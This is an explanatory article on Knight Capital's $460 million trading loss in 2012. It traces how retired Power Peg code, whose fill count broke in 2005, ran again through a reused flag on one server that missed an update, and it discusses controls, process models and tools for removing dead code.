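# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the order router that kept no account of its positions

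## Knight Capital, its order router and the morning of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was a financial firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey, that traded shares for other brokers and for itself. On the morning of Wednesday 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, sent US stock markets millions of orders that no customer had asked for. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Knight first put the cost of disposing of the unwanted holdings at $440 million, and the figure later rose above $460 million. The immediate cause was software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, which ran that morning with nothing in it to make it stop.

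Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to stay in business, and in 2013 it merged with another trading firm, GETCO. That October, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, fined Knight $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the Market Access Rule, a 2010 regulation that requires brokers with direct access to the markets to control the risks of that access. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the fullest public account of the morning of 1 August.

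### Market makers, spreads and positions

An individual who buys shares places the order with a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers (as a broker) and for its own account (as a dealer). According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021*, the broker-dealer may send the order to a stock exchange, an alternative trading system or an off-exchange market maker. A market maker stands ready, more or less continuously, to buy and sell a stock at prices it quotes itself. Knight was a broker-dealer whose largest business was market making.

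At any moment a stock has two prices. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the ask (or offer) is the lowest price anyone is offering to accept. The gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $20.00 and the ask is $20.02, a market maker that buys 100 shares at the bid from one customer and sells them at the ask to another earns $2. Kiplinger's *What Is a Market Maker?* explains that the business is profitable, despite such small gains, because the firm trades so many shares. A trader who does the reverse, buying 100 shares at the ask and selling them at the bid, loses $2 each time.

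Between the purchase and the sale, the market maker holds a position. It is long if it owns the shares, and loses money if the price falls. It is short if it has sold shares it does not own, which it must buy later, and loses money if the price has risen by then. A firm that is long $3 million of one stock and short $2 million of another has a net position of $1 million and a gross position of $5 million. The net position shows how exposed the firm is to a rise or fall of the whole market. The gross position is the better guide to how much the firm must trade to close all its positions.

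### The size of the firm

Knight filled orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, competing with Citadel, UBS and Citigroup. It paid brokers to send it those orders. Its second-quarter report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (Knight Capital Group, 2012), lists $20.2 million of such payments, against revenue of $289 million. The firm was founded in 1995 and had 1,418 employees in early 2012 (Popper, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012).

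The SEC put Knight's share of all trading in listed US stocks at about 10 percent throughout 2011 and 2012. Popper cited an estimate of 11 percent for January to May 2012 from Tabb Group, a data company. Figures near 17 percent also circulate, but they are shares of New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq volume alone. SMARS, the order router, generally accounted for 1 percent or a little more of US trading, or roughly a tenth of Knight's volume.

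### Parent orders and child orders

SMARS received orders, called parent orders, from other parts of Knight's trading platform. To fill them, it sent smaller orders, called child orders, to exchanges and other venues. A completed trade against an order is called an execution, or fill.

The router splits large orders because a US stock trades on many venues at once, each with a limited number of shares on offer at the best price. A large order sent whole to one venue will use up those shares and then buy at worse prices. Take a parent order to buy 1,000 shares when one exchange has 400 on offer at the best price and another has 300. The router can send a child order for 400 to the first and one for 300 to the second, wait for the executions, and send more child orders for the remaining 300 as sellers appear. To do this, it has to subtract the shares already bought from the 1,000 wanted and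 stop when none are left to buy, which the retired software that ran on 1 August no longer did.

### The Retail Liquidity Program

Knight was changing SMARS that week because of a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Market makers such as Knight had drawn most small investors' orders away from the exchange, partly because they could fill those orders at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. The NYSE could not match this because SEC rules barred exchanges from accepting orders priced in steps smaller than a cent for stocks above $1. In October 2011 it asked for an exemption and permission to run a one-year pilot, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012) granted both in July 2012.

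Under the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), approved firms could place hidden orders at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public price. When such an order was waiting, the exchange published a signal giving the stock and side (buy or sell) but not the price or size. A broker approved to do so could then send an individual investor's order to trade against it. In the example above, an investor buying 100 shares might pay $20.019 a share instead of the public ask of $20.02, saving ten cents in total.

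The exchange openly presented the scheme as competition for firms that filled retail orders in-house. The day after the loss, Fortune guessed that Knight had been upgrading its software to get around the scheme, but the SEC later said Knight had changed the software so that its customers could take part.

Firms had to update their software to take part because the new orders carried new codes. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice of 17 July, set out three types of order for brokers acting for retail investors, each with its own code in the routing field of the electronic message. One type traded only against the hidden orders, another could also trade with the exchange's ordinary orders, and the third could go on to other markets. The notice gave 1 August as the starting date.

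No rule obliged Knight to join the NYSE's new platform on the first day; the pressure to do so was commercial. The SEC had approved the platform only four weeks before the launch, and Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) quoted critics who thought that exchanges were changing their rules faster than trading firms could test their systems. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, objected that exchanges normally start a new platform with a few test stocks, whereas the NYSE had opened this one for all. NYSE officials replied that the details had been public since October, that Knight and others had tested the system successfully earlier in the year, and that they had told firms to use it for only a few stocks at first. The technical specifications dated from January. Knight's rivals faced the same date and seem to have had no similar trouble,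 which makes it unlikely that the timetable was the main fault. InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* reported that Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said the bug had "nothing to do" with the NYSE.

### The morning and its totals

The times below are New York time. The sequence of events comes from the SEC. The end time comes from Fortune and is consistent with the SEC's "approximately 45 minutes".

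| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new RLP code on the SMARS servers in stages. A technician misses one server of the eight. |
| 1 August, about 8:01 | An internal Knight system starts sending automated e-mails about an error in SMARS. Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens and do not act on them. |
| Before 9:30 | Knight receives customer orders meant for the opening auction, among them the 212 that will cause the trouble. |
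| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server begins sending child orders in rapid sequence and does not stop when the parent orders are full. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

The 212 parent orders were small orders from retail customers. In trying to fill them, SMARS sent millions of child orders, and the SEC counted over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. On average, each parent order led to nearly 19,000 executions and almost 1.9 million shares traded. Executions averaged around 100 shares each, at a rate of roughly 1,500 per second.

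The volume alone was not absurd for Knight. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the firm's normal trading at around 725 million shares a day. On 1 August one faulty process traded more than half that number before 10:15 a.m. The resulting positions were more unusual, because a market maker's purchases and sales in a stock mostly cancel out, and these did not. When the orders stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

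The two sums net to only $350 million, but the gross position was about $6.65 billion. A month earlier, on 30 June, Knight Capital Group had reported that the whole firm owned $1.64 billion of shares and had sold $1.26 billion short, so SMARS had built up more than twice the group's usual stock positions. The group's equity, meaning what its owners would have had left after all debts were paid, was $1.5 billion.

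### How good the sources are

Most of this account rests on the SEC's order, a settlement that Knight agreed to "without admitting or denying the findings". No court tested those findings. The SEC wrote the order to support particular charges, so it is detailed on the controls that Knight lacked and brief on how the software worked. Knight's source code has never been published, so any line-by-line account of the fault is a reconstruction. Still, the SEC had Knight's cooperation and fourteen months to investigate, which nobody else had, and where its order conflicts with another account, the order deserves the benefit of the doubt. The order is also more careful than the SEC's press release. In the press release, the SEC wrote that the router sent "more than 4 million orders", but in the order it reported millions of orders and 4 million executions. A stock order can fill in several pieces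 or not at all, so the number of orders and the number of executions can differ.

Knight's filings explain the finances better than the causes of the loss, as the company wrote the first of them in August 2012, when its internal review had barely begun. In that filing, Knight Capital Group blamed trading software installed "that day", 1 August, but the SEC found that the installation had started on 27 July. Knight also said that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their net capital requirements (the minimum of liquid funds that a broker must keep) "at all times", while the SEC wrote of "significant net capital problems". Both statements may be true, since the SEC did not charge Knight with breaking the capital rule.

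The best-known early explanation came from Nanex, a market-data firm run by Eric Scott Hunsader. Durden, writing for the financial blog ZeroHedge, reproduced its text in full. Nanex believed that Knight had accidentally released a test program, built to send patterns of buy and sell orders to Knight's new market-making software in the laboratory, and that this "Tester" was running on the live exchange. In the public record of trades, Nanex saw rapid, repeated purchases at the ask and sales at the bid in some stocks. It argued that a test might produce this pattern but no sensible trading strategy would. It interpreted two sudden drops in trading, at 9:48 and 9:52, as restarts of the system, and thought that someone had found and stopped the program just before 10:00.

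The SEC's findings superseded this theory. The program was an old trading function, not a test tool, and the orders went on for about 45 minutes. The findings did not supersede the trade patterns, which anyone with the data could check, and Nanex was nearly right that the program did not track its net position. The drops at 9:48 and 9:52 may reflect something Knight's staff did, though the SEC gave no times for their attempts to fix the problem. Nanex's inferences called for some caution anyway, because it was a regular critic of high-speed trading firms and the industry accused Hunsader of drawing the wrong conclusions from his charts, according to Bloomberg's *Speed Traders Meet Nightmare on Elm Street With Nanex*.

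*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a later essay by an engineer, is the source of much of the technical detail in retellings of the case. Its author draws on public documents and on people who worked at Knight, and admits to telling the story "second- or third-hand". Several details do not match the SEC's order. The essay gives ten servers where the SEC found eight, and positions of $7.65 billion where the SEC's figures add up to $6.65 billion. It describes the RLP as a new line of business at Knight, when it was the NYSE's programme. It also attributes the missed server to an installation script that failed without reporting an error. This may be consistent with the SEC's finding that a technician did not copy the code, but no public document confirms it. The essay is still useful for what it suggests about the old function's purpose and why Knight left it in place, if read as an informed colleague's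 hearsay.

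## How retired code ran again and why it did not stop

The eighth server ran Power Peg, a function of SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The SEC did not explain what Power Peg was for. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight's market makers used it to trade by hand. A trader opened a Power Peg order at a chosen price, SMARS put the order back at that price each time someone traded against it, and the trader cancelled it when the market was about to move. This is hearsay, but it fits the SEC's description of a function that kept sending child orders until a running count showed that the parent order was full.

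Between 2003 and 2012, Knight took four steps that did no harm individually: it left the retired function installed, moved the code that counted the function's filled shares elsewhere, reused its flag for a new feature, and failed to remove the function from one server.

### Dormant, dead and deactivated code

Dormant code is code that nobody intends to use any more but is still installed and can run if something calls it. Power Peg was dormant for nine years. The SEC said it "remained present and callable".

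A bug is a mistake in what a program does when it runs. Power Peg presumably worked when Knight retired it, so it was dormant but not yet faulty. It developed a bug two years later, when no one was using it and would notice.

Dead code cannot run, whatever data the program receives. *Proposed revision of XYQ* (Keaton, 2010), a draft for an international standards group on programming languages, gives the example of a program that sets a number to zero and then tests whether it is zero. The instructions for a nonzero value are dead because that case never arises. Deactivated code can run, but only under conditions somebody has chosen. A manufacturer might ship one program for two models of aircraft, with a section that runs only when a technician has set a particular pin on the circuit board.

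The distinction comes from DO-178, the standard that aviation regulators apply to aircraft software. The 1992 version, DO-178B, which Keaton quotes, defines dead code as code that cannot execute in the computer's working configuration and that nobody can trace to a requirement (a written statement of something the software has to do). Deactivated code, by design, either should never execute or executes only in certain configurations.

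The 2011 version, DO-178C, requires more of the manufacturer. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes, it makes clear that deactivated code is intentional and traceable to a requirement. The manufacturer has to identify such code during planning, say how it will prevent accidental activation, build a mechanism to do so, and develop the deactivated code in the same way as the rest. The standard allows lighter development and testing only where the code should not run in any configuration, and it makes no such allowance for dead code. Keaton notes that safety standards often prohibit dead code because no requirement accounts for it, and he recommends removing it as far as practical. Manufacturers evidently had trouble telling dead code from deactivated code. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's engineers,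 records that DO-178C corrected "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code and added a list of things that people often mistake for dead code.

DO-178C does not apply to finance, but it is a useful measure of what Knight had not done. Power Peg was not dead code, because an order with the right flag could call it. Nor was it deactivated in the standard's sense, because no plan provided for it and, as far as the public record shows, nothing in the router blocked a call. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that Knight took some precautions on the sending side by marking the flag as obsolete, moving its users to other functions, and setting the programs that sent orders to SMARS not to use it. Power Peg was therefore safe only as long as nobody sent the flag. Keaton's entry on dead and deactivated code also covers code that programmers believe to be dead but that runs by accident, which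 fits this case well.

Engineers vary in how they use the terms "dead code" and "dormant code". NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats the two as fundamentally the same and advises removing both. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* gives a practical reason for grouping them. Engineers can be wrong about which code is unreachable, and test programmes usually leave out code that the current mission does not need, so if such code does run, nobody has checked what it will do.

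### The count that moved in 2005

While Power Peg was in use, a cumulative quantity function added up the shares executed for each parent order. Power Peg used this total in a stop condition, a test that ends a program's activity. When the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code sequence so that another application could also use it. The SEC found that Knight inadvertently disabled the count in Power Peg by moving the function, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The fault had no effect for seven years because no orders called Power Peg.

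The SEC did not say exactly how the move broke the count. The most likely explanation is that the count then ran too early. SMARS can count an execution only after it has happened, so a count that runs before Power Peg has sent any orders will come to zero. The pseudo-code below follows that explanation and is reconstructed from the SEC's description, not copied from Knight's code.

```
RECONSTRUCTION

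Before 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order for 100 shares
        filled = filled + shares executed

After 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order for 100 shares
```

The "while" line contains the stop condition. The program repeats the indented lines below it as long as the comparison is true. The two versions differ only in the line that updates the count.

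Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and each child order fills completely.

| Child order | Shares actually bought | Count before 2005 | Next step | Count after 2005 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
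| 5 | 500 | 500 | Stop | 0 | Send another |
| 6 | 600 | – | – | 0 | Send another |
| 19,000 | 1,900,000 | – | – | 0 | Send another |

When the count works, Power Peg sends five child orders and stops. Without the count, it compares zero with 500 every time, so it keeps sending orders. A parent order for 100 shares would set off the same endless series as one for 5,000.

The real code was certainly more complicated. A router handles many orders at once and can send a child order before it has finished with the previous one. Knight may also have moved the whole test along with the count, leaving Power Peg with nothing to compare. In either case, the market would have received the same orders, which the SEC described as child orders sent "in rapid sequence" regardless of how many shares had already traded.

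Power Peg had lost the feedback that let the result of one order affect the next. In the earlier version, each execution raised the count and brought the program closer to stopping. In the later version, the exchanges still reported executions to Knight, and another part of the order-handling system registered that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the code that decided whether to send another order.

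Power Peg's trades made no difference to what it did next. This is different from feedback that makes a process speed up, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

The SEC's totals work out to about 1,480 executions a second, or seven a second for each of the 212 parent orders. At that rate, a 500-share order would be filled in less than a second. Power Peg kept going for 45 minutes and averaged about 1.9 million shares per parent order. If every customer had wanted 500 shares, the 212 orders would have totaled 106,000 shares.

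These are averages from rounded figures, and the SEC did not publish a breakdown by order. The pace probably rose during the morning, because Knight removed the new code from the seven good servers and more orders then reached Power Peg. The average execution was 99 shares, close to the usual US trading unit of 100, so 100 shares is a reasonable guess for the size of each child order, though an execution may fill only part of an order.

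A second stop condition that did not depend on the count would have contained the fault. Rules for safety-critical programming often require a fixed upper bound on every loop (a group of instructions that repeats), so that it ends even if its main test fails. If Power Peg had been limited to 100 child orders per parent order, the 212 parent orders could have produced at most about 2.1 million shares at 99 shares per child order, roughly half of one percent of what Knight traded. A real limit would have to allow for large orders, but these were small orders from retail customers, and even a high limit would have stopped them early.

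### One flag with two meanings

In 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code for the Retail Liquidity Program, intending it to replace Power Peg. Orders for the programme needed a flag to make SMARS run the new function, and Knight reused the flag that had once called Power Peg. The SEC gave no reason for this, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* explains that each order message had a fixed number of bits (ones and zeros) to serve as flags, and none was free. Adding a bit would presumably have meant changing the message format in every program that wrote or read it, so it was easier to take one that nobody used.

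The same flag now had two meanings, depending on which version of the code read it.

| Code on the server | Flag set to "no" | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, with Power Peg | SMARS handles the order normally | Power Peg runs and does not stop |
| New code, with the RLP function | SMARS handles the order normally | The RLP function runs and handles the order correctly |

From 2005 until late July 2012, every server had the old code, but nobody sent orders with the flag set to "yes". On 1 August, all eight servers received such orders. Seven had the new code to handle them, but the eighth still had the old code.

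The table also shows why Knight did not discover its mistake before the launch. Until orders arrived with the flag set to "yes", the eighth server worked as well as the other seven. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight ran the new software for three days before the launch and found no errors. It also successfully tested RLP orders on one of the live servers, which happened to have the new code. If Knight chose that server at random from the eight, it had one chance in eight of finding the fault.

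### Why one server kept the old code

According to the SEC, a technician did not copy the new code to one server, and nobody at Knight realised that this server still had Power Peg and lacked the new function. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check for SMARS, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for developing and installing code.

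*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a more elaborate account, in which the official procedure was to install new code by hand, one server at a time. To avoid missing any, somebody on the operations team had written a script that went through the servers automatically. If the script could not connect to a server, it continued with the rest and still reported success at the end. On 27 July one server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, and it later came back into service with the old code. Nobody had tested the script, because one person had written it just for convenience.

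The SEC's account carries more weight than the essay's, which is second-hand and puts the whole installation on one day, whereas the SEC found that it took several. The two accounts are compatible on the central point, since a technician who relied on a faulty script would also have failed to copy the code. The SEC was concerned with the missing procedure and may have had no reason to describe the script.

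The right remedy depends on whether the script existed. The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event. A colleague with a list of all eight servers would very likely have noticed if a technician had forgotten one, but if a script had reported success, a colleague who read the report would have seen nothing wrong. Checking which version is running on each server and comparing all eight would work in both cases.

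### Taking away one link at a time

Without seeing the code, we can only infer whether the event would still have happened if Knight had got just one of these things right, but most of these inferences are fairly safe.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would still have missed the new code in July 2012, but the "yes" flag would have activated nothing. The server might have rejected the orders or treated them as ordinary ones. At worst, some retail customers would have waited for their trades or missed a saving of a fraction of a cent per share.

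Now suppose Power Peg had stayed but its count had still worked. On 1 August it would have run by mistake, filled each parent order and stopped. The orders would have gone through the wrong function, and Knight would have bought and sold the right number of shares. (*The Knight Capital Disaster* has the old count cancelling an order only at some very large number, in which case a working count would have done less good. The SEC found that it stopped when the parent order was full, and the SEC is the better source.)

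A retest in 2005 is a weaker remedy than a working count, because somebody has to act on the result. The SEC wrote that a retest "could have identified" the damage. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight's tests for Power Peg began to fail during the changes of 2005, and staff deleted them because nobody used the function any more. If that is true, Knight had a warning and disregarded it. Measuring test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, could later have given another. NASA tells its project managers to act on any code that no test reaches, because either a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code is dead or deactivated. With its tests gone, Power Peg would have shown up as such code.

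A new flag would probably have been enough too, because the old code had no instructions for a flag created in 2012 and programs generally ignore bits they don't use. This is the least certain of the answers, since it depends on how the old code read its flags. The SEC did not list the reuse among Knight's violations, perhaps because reusing a flag is safe once the old function has been removed.

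If the new code had reached all eight servers, no order could have triggered Power Peg when the market opened, and Knight would have had no reason to remove the new code later.

Any one of these corrections would have prevented the loss, or very probably would have, so neither the missed server nor any of the other three faults caused it alone. Writers on the case still tend to pick one. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) lists Knight in a table of costly software failures and summarises it as an error in operations in which one server was not updated. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) mentions only the reused flag. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would give readers different ideas of what to fix.

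An early commentary on the SEC's order, jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, counts the 2003 decision to leave the code in place and the missing retest of 2005 as the two biggest failures, and the missing retest as the bigger of the two. It considers the unchecked installation of 2012 perhaps the least serious.

This ranking can be judged by how long each correction would have protected the firm. A correct installation would have protected it only until somebody put the old code back, which Knight's staff did on seven servers that same morning. A working count would have protected it against an accidental call from any source, but only if Knight had kept testing a function it did not use. Deleting the function would have protected it permanently. On this measure, jrvarma.in is right to put the installation last, but the failure to delete Power Peg looks more serious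 than the failure to retest it, because Knight needed to retest the function only while it remained in the code.

Carelessly removing Power Peg, however, might have broken something that customers depended on, while leaving it alone appeared harmless. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight had written SMARS in some haste, and parts of Power Peg were entangled with the rest of the router. Knight also still had a use for the counting function in 2005.

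jrvarma.in also points out that the two failures it considers biggest came before the Market Access Rule, which dates from November 2010, and suggests that the SEC may have found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million because a technician had missed a server. The objection has some force as regards the decisions of 2003 and 2005. But the unused code was still on the servers, and still callable, on every day after the rule took effect in July 2011. The SEC charged Knight with lacking controls to prevent that code from running, which was as true in 2012 as it had been in 2005.

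None of these accounts considers a further correction, which was to split the installation in two. Knight removed Power Peg and gave its flag to the new function in the same installation. It could have removed Power Peg first, while nobody was sending the flag, and installed the new function some weeks later. A server missed in the first round would have kept the old code without harm, and the second round would have given Knight another chance to replace it. Power Peg would have run only if Knight had missed the same server twice. Knight did not have to wait for the SEC to approve the NYSE's programme before removing Power Peg.

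Bernardi and colleagues cite Knight in support of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. They explain that no tool can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but tools can do so for restricted kinds of program, and some programming languages accept only programs that provably end. Such a tool might well have rejected Power Peg after the 2005 change, but only if someone had applied it to a function that was no longer in use. Proving the new code correct would not have prevented the installation error, because that code worked correctly on seven servers and the problem was on the eighth.

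### Tools for removing unused code

Most firms, like Knight, keep old code because removing it takes time and brings no visible benefit. Researchers have recently tried to reduce that work with language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and code.

In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick out suspect lines in a program and a larger one to judge whether those lines are dead and propose a correction. They report F1 scores above 94 percent for unused and unreachable code. (An F1 score combines the share of code identified as dead that really is dead with the share of all dead code that is identified.) This is a good result for dead code, but Power Peg was dormant, because an order with a "yes" flag could still reach it. A perfect detector of unreachable code would have been right to leave it alone. Nobody could have learned from the source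 code alone that orders no longer carried the flag, because that depended on how people were using the system.

Chandratre and Datar's system has such information. They work at DoorDash, a US delivery company. Its engineers use more than 56,000 feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of a program on or off without a new installation, and add about 2,300 a month. In May 2026 the company counted 1,659 stale flags, mostly meaning ones that the code still refers to but that nobody has changed for at least 90 days. It estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove one by hand. Chandratre and Datar also cite earlier research that found that about a quarter of the flags in open-source projects lasted more than eight years, which makes Power Peg's nine years of disuse look less unusual.

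Their system first looks up the flag's current value in the live service. The default value in the code may be different, so a tool that read only the code could delete the branch in use and keep the obsolete one. After an engineer confirms the value, a language model removes the flag and the redundant code, then runs the tests. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 unchanged and 14 after minor revision, while five needed substantial work by hand. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model charges. At that price the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, not counting the engineers' time for checking.

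The evidence is limited because the system's developers evaluated it themselves, at one company, trying each flag once. They observed no new bugs from the 50 removals but do not say how long they looked, and their two breakdowns of the 14 revisions disagree. They also mistake Knight's $460 million loss on its unintended trades for the value of those trades, though this does not affect their results. In all five failures, the model missed one or two connections in a long chain of files. This gives some support to the Knight engineers who thought Power Peg was too entangled to remove, if *The Knight Capital Disaster* is right about them.

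The DoorDash approach looks like a sound remedy for what Knight did in 2003. It also makes a reuse like the one in 2012 less likely, because DoorDash's flags have names instead of positions in a fixed set of bits, and a programmer who needs a new flag can simply make up a name. But the system edits source code, and by 27 July 2012 Knight already had a version of SMARS in which the new function replaced Power Peg. The remaining old code was on a server, and finding it would have required checking what each server was running.

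## What the firm's systems recorded about the positions

Power Peg had no working count of the shares it traded, and some accounts of the loss make the broader claim that Knight's systems had no representation of their positions. An essay on Edge, a website about science and ideas, describes the software as "oblivious to its errors". Bernardi and colleagues write that the software had no safeguards to detect or restrict abnormal trading loops.

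The faulty code in SMARS kept no account of its positions, but the firm had other systems that did, though none of them could stop the router. While Power Peg was trading, another Knight program recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, an account collected the surplus shares, and a screen showed senior staff the positions as they grew.

Some early descriptions were more careful. The SEC's press release says only that the router was "unable to recognize when orders had been filled". *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, a WatersTechnology article from soon after the loss, reports a guess by George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. He thought the algorithm was failing to register its fills and so kept trading when it should have shut off. Michaels was right about the router, and he did not claim that the firm's other systems also failed to register the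 fills.

### Records, models and links

A record is a stored fact, for example that an account holds $5 million of shares. A model gives the fact meaning by comparing it with something else, such as a rule that this account should never hold more than $2 million. A link connects the record or the model to something that can stop the activity.

A water tank with a gauge has a record of its level. A red line on the gauge adds a simple model by showing which levels are too high. The tank will still overflow unless somebody turns off the water or the gauge controls the inlet valve. A toilet cistern controls its valve but keeps hardly any record. The rising water lifts a float that closes the valve, and nobody can look up the level afterwards.

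Knight had added an automatic stop to another of its trading systems. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and the following Monday morning its Lead Market Making desk mistakenly kept using the test data to produce automated quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight responded in part by making that system stop quoting after it received any execution, whether or not the trade was a good one.

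A router could not work under such a crude rule, because it has to keep going after most of its executions. To stop at the right time, it has to compare what it has done with what it was supposed to do.

### Leveson's process model

Such a comparison requires what Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls a process model. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, a controller is a person or machine that acts on a process to keep it within bounds. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it.

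A process model contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the required relationships among its variables. A thermostat's model contains the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a few rules about heating. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heater. A sensor reports the rising temperature, the thermostat updates its model, and it turns the heater off at the set temperature. An air traffic controller needs a far larger model, but Leveson says it must contain the same types of information, whether it is in a program or in a person's head.

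Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that in software the process model may be contained in the variables the program uses to decide what to do. Two numbers and a rule for comparing them can therefore be enough to give a program a process model, even if it has no understanding of markets or money.

Her term covers both the record and the model as defined above, and it assumes the link, because a controller by definition has some power to act. At Knight it helps to keep the record, the model and the link separate, because components differed in which of the three they had.

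### The process model that SMARS lost

Until 2005, Power Peg met all of Leveson's conditions. Its goal was to fill the parent order, it acted by sending child orders, and it observed the results through the exchanges' execution reports. Its process model was the number of shares filled, the number ordered, and a rule to stop when the two were equal.

When Knight moved the counting function in 2005, Power Peg could still send orders but was cut off from the count. Leveson lists ways a controller with a faulty process model can cause an accident, and one of them, applying a control action for too long, fits this case exactly. She also uses Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change to one part of a system without the changes that other parts then need. Knight did this when it moved the counting function without changing Power Peg to match.

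Even when Power Peg worked, its process model did not include Knight's positions. If a customer orders 500 shares and the router buys 500, the shares go to the customer and Knight's own holdings stay the same. Knight acquires a position only if the router buys a 501st share. A router that stops once the order is filled can therefore be safe without any record of what the firm owns. On 1 August, Power Peg lacked a count of the shares filled for each order, which is simpler than a record of Knight's positions.

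A record of positions would still have been useful as a second defence, because it could have exposed a mistake in the count. The sell orders that SMARS sent carried one piece of information about positions, and it was often wrong. Regulation SHO, the SEC's rules on short selling, requires brokers to mark a sell order "long" if the seller owns the shares and, with some exceptions, "short" if not. The SEC found that many of the orders on 1 August were short sales that Knight had marked "long", but it did not explain how this happened. Perhaps each child order copied its parent order's mark, which would have been correct for a customer selling shares he owned but incorrect for everything Knight sold after filling that customer's order.

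### Whether the router should have had checks of its own

Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the orders reached SMARS. The SEC found such controls in the customer interface, in the internal order management system, and in the system that filled customers' orders in-house. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes the same arrangement, in which the trading servers checked the risks accurately and SMARS, which was built for speed, carried out whatever they sent.

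The SEC criticised this arrangement, but the blog jrvarma.in defended it, arguing that code called only by other code would not normally carry out control checks. Once a program has verified a customer's password, it would be absurd for every later routine to ask for it again.

SMARS created new orders, which did not exist when the earlier programs ran their checks, so a later check would not have been redundant, as a second check of the same password would be. The earlier programs handled 212 small orders from retail customers and had no reason to reject any of them. SMARS then generated millions of child orders, which only a check inside SMARS or after it could have covered. The SEC's example of a missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

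### The component that registered the filled orders

The SEC devotes only one sentence to the part of Knight's order-handling system that registered that the parent orders had been filled. It does not name this part or say whether it had ever been able to send that information to SMARS.

To establish that an order is full, a program has to make the same comparison that Power Peg had once used to stop sending orders. So Knight's systems were still making that comparison on 1 August, apparently correctly, but in a part that had no control over the router.

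The router did not need to repeat the calculation. A message that an order was full would have been enough if Power Peg had an instruction to stop on receiving one. Power Peg's original instructions relied on the count, so connecting the router to the other component would also have required changing Power Peg.

### The 33 Account

The shares that Power Peg bought and sold in excess of customers' orders went into a Knight account called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several types of positions, including executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order.

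In the earlier example of a 500-share order with child orders of 100, the first five executions fill the order. The sixth has no unfilled part of the order to match, so its 100 shares go to the 33 Account, as do the shares from every later execution. If the customers' orders averaged 500 shares, more than 99.9 percent of the faulty trading passed through the 33 Account.

The 33 Account therefore held a fairly accurate record of the unwanted trades. Knight had limited the account's gross position to $2 million, a small sum for a firm of its size, which suggests that it expected the account to hold only small, miscellaneous positions. If nearly all of the final $6.65 billion was in the account, as the SEC's description implies, the account held more than 3,300 times its limit. It had probably passed that limit within seconds of the market opening.

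Exceeding the account's $2 million limit triggered no automatic response. The SEC found that Knight had not connected the account to any automated control on the firm's overall financial exposure, so someone had to remember the limit and act on it.

### Why the account did not reveal the source

According to the SEC, staff could not quickly tell what the positions in the 33 Account were or where they came from, because the account held positions from several sources. It was similar to a suspense account, where bookkeepers put entries they do not yet know how to classify. A balance in a suspense account means that something is unresolved, but many different problems can produce the same balance.

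Suppose that the account suddenly shows 10,000 shares of some company. An exchange may have reported a trade twice, in which case half of the shares do not exist. Knight's matching program may have lost track of a customer's order, and then the shares are real but belong to the customer. Or the router may have bought 10,000 shares too many. Shutting down the router is the right response only if the router is at fault, and the balance gives no indication of that. (These cases are illustrations. The SEC did not list what the account usually held.)

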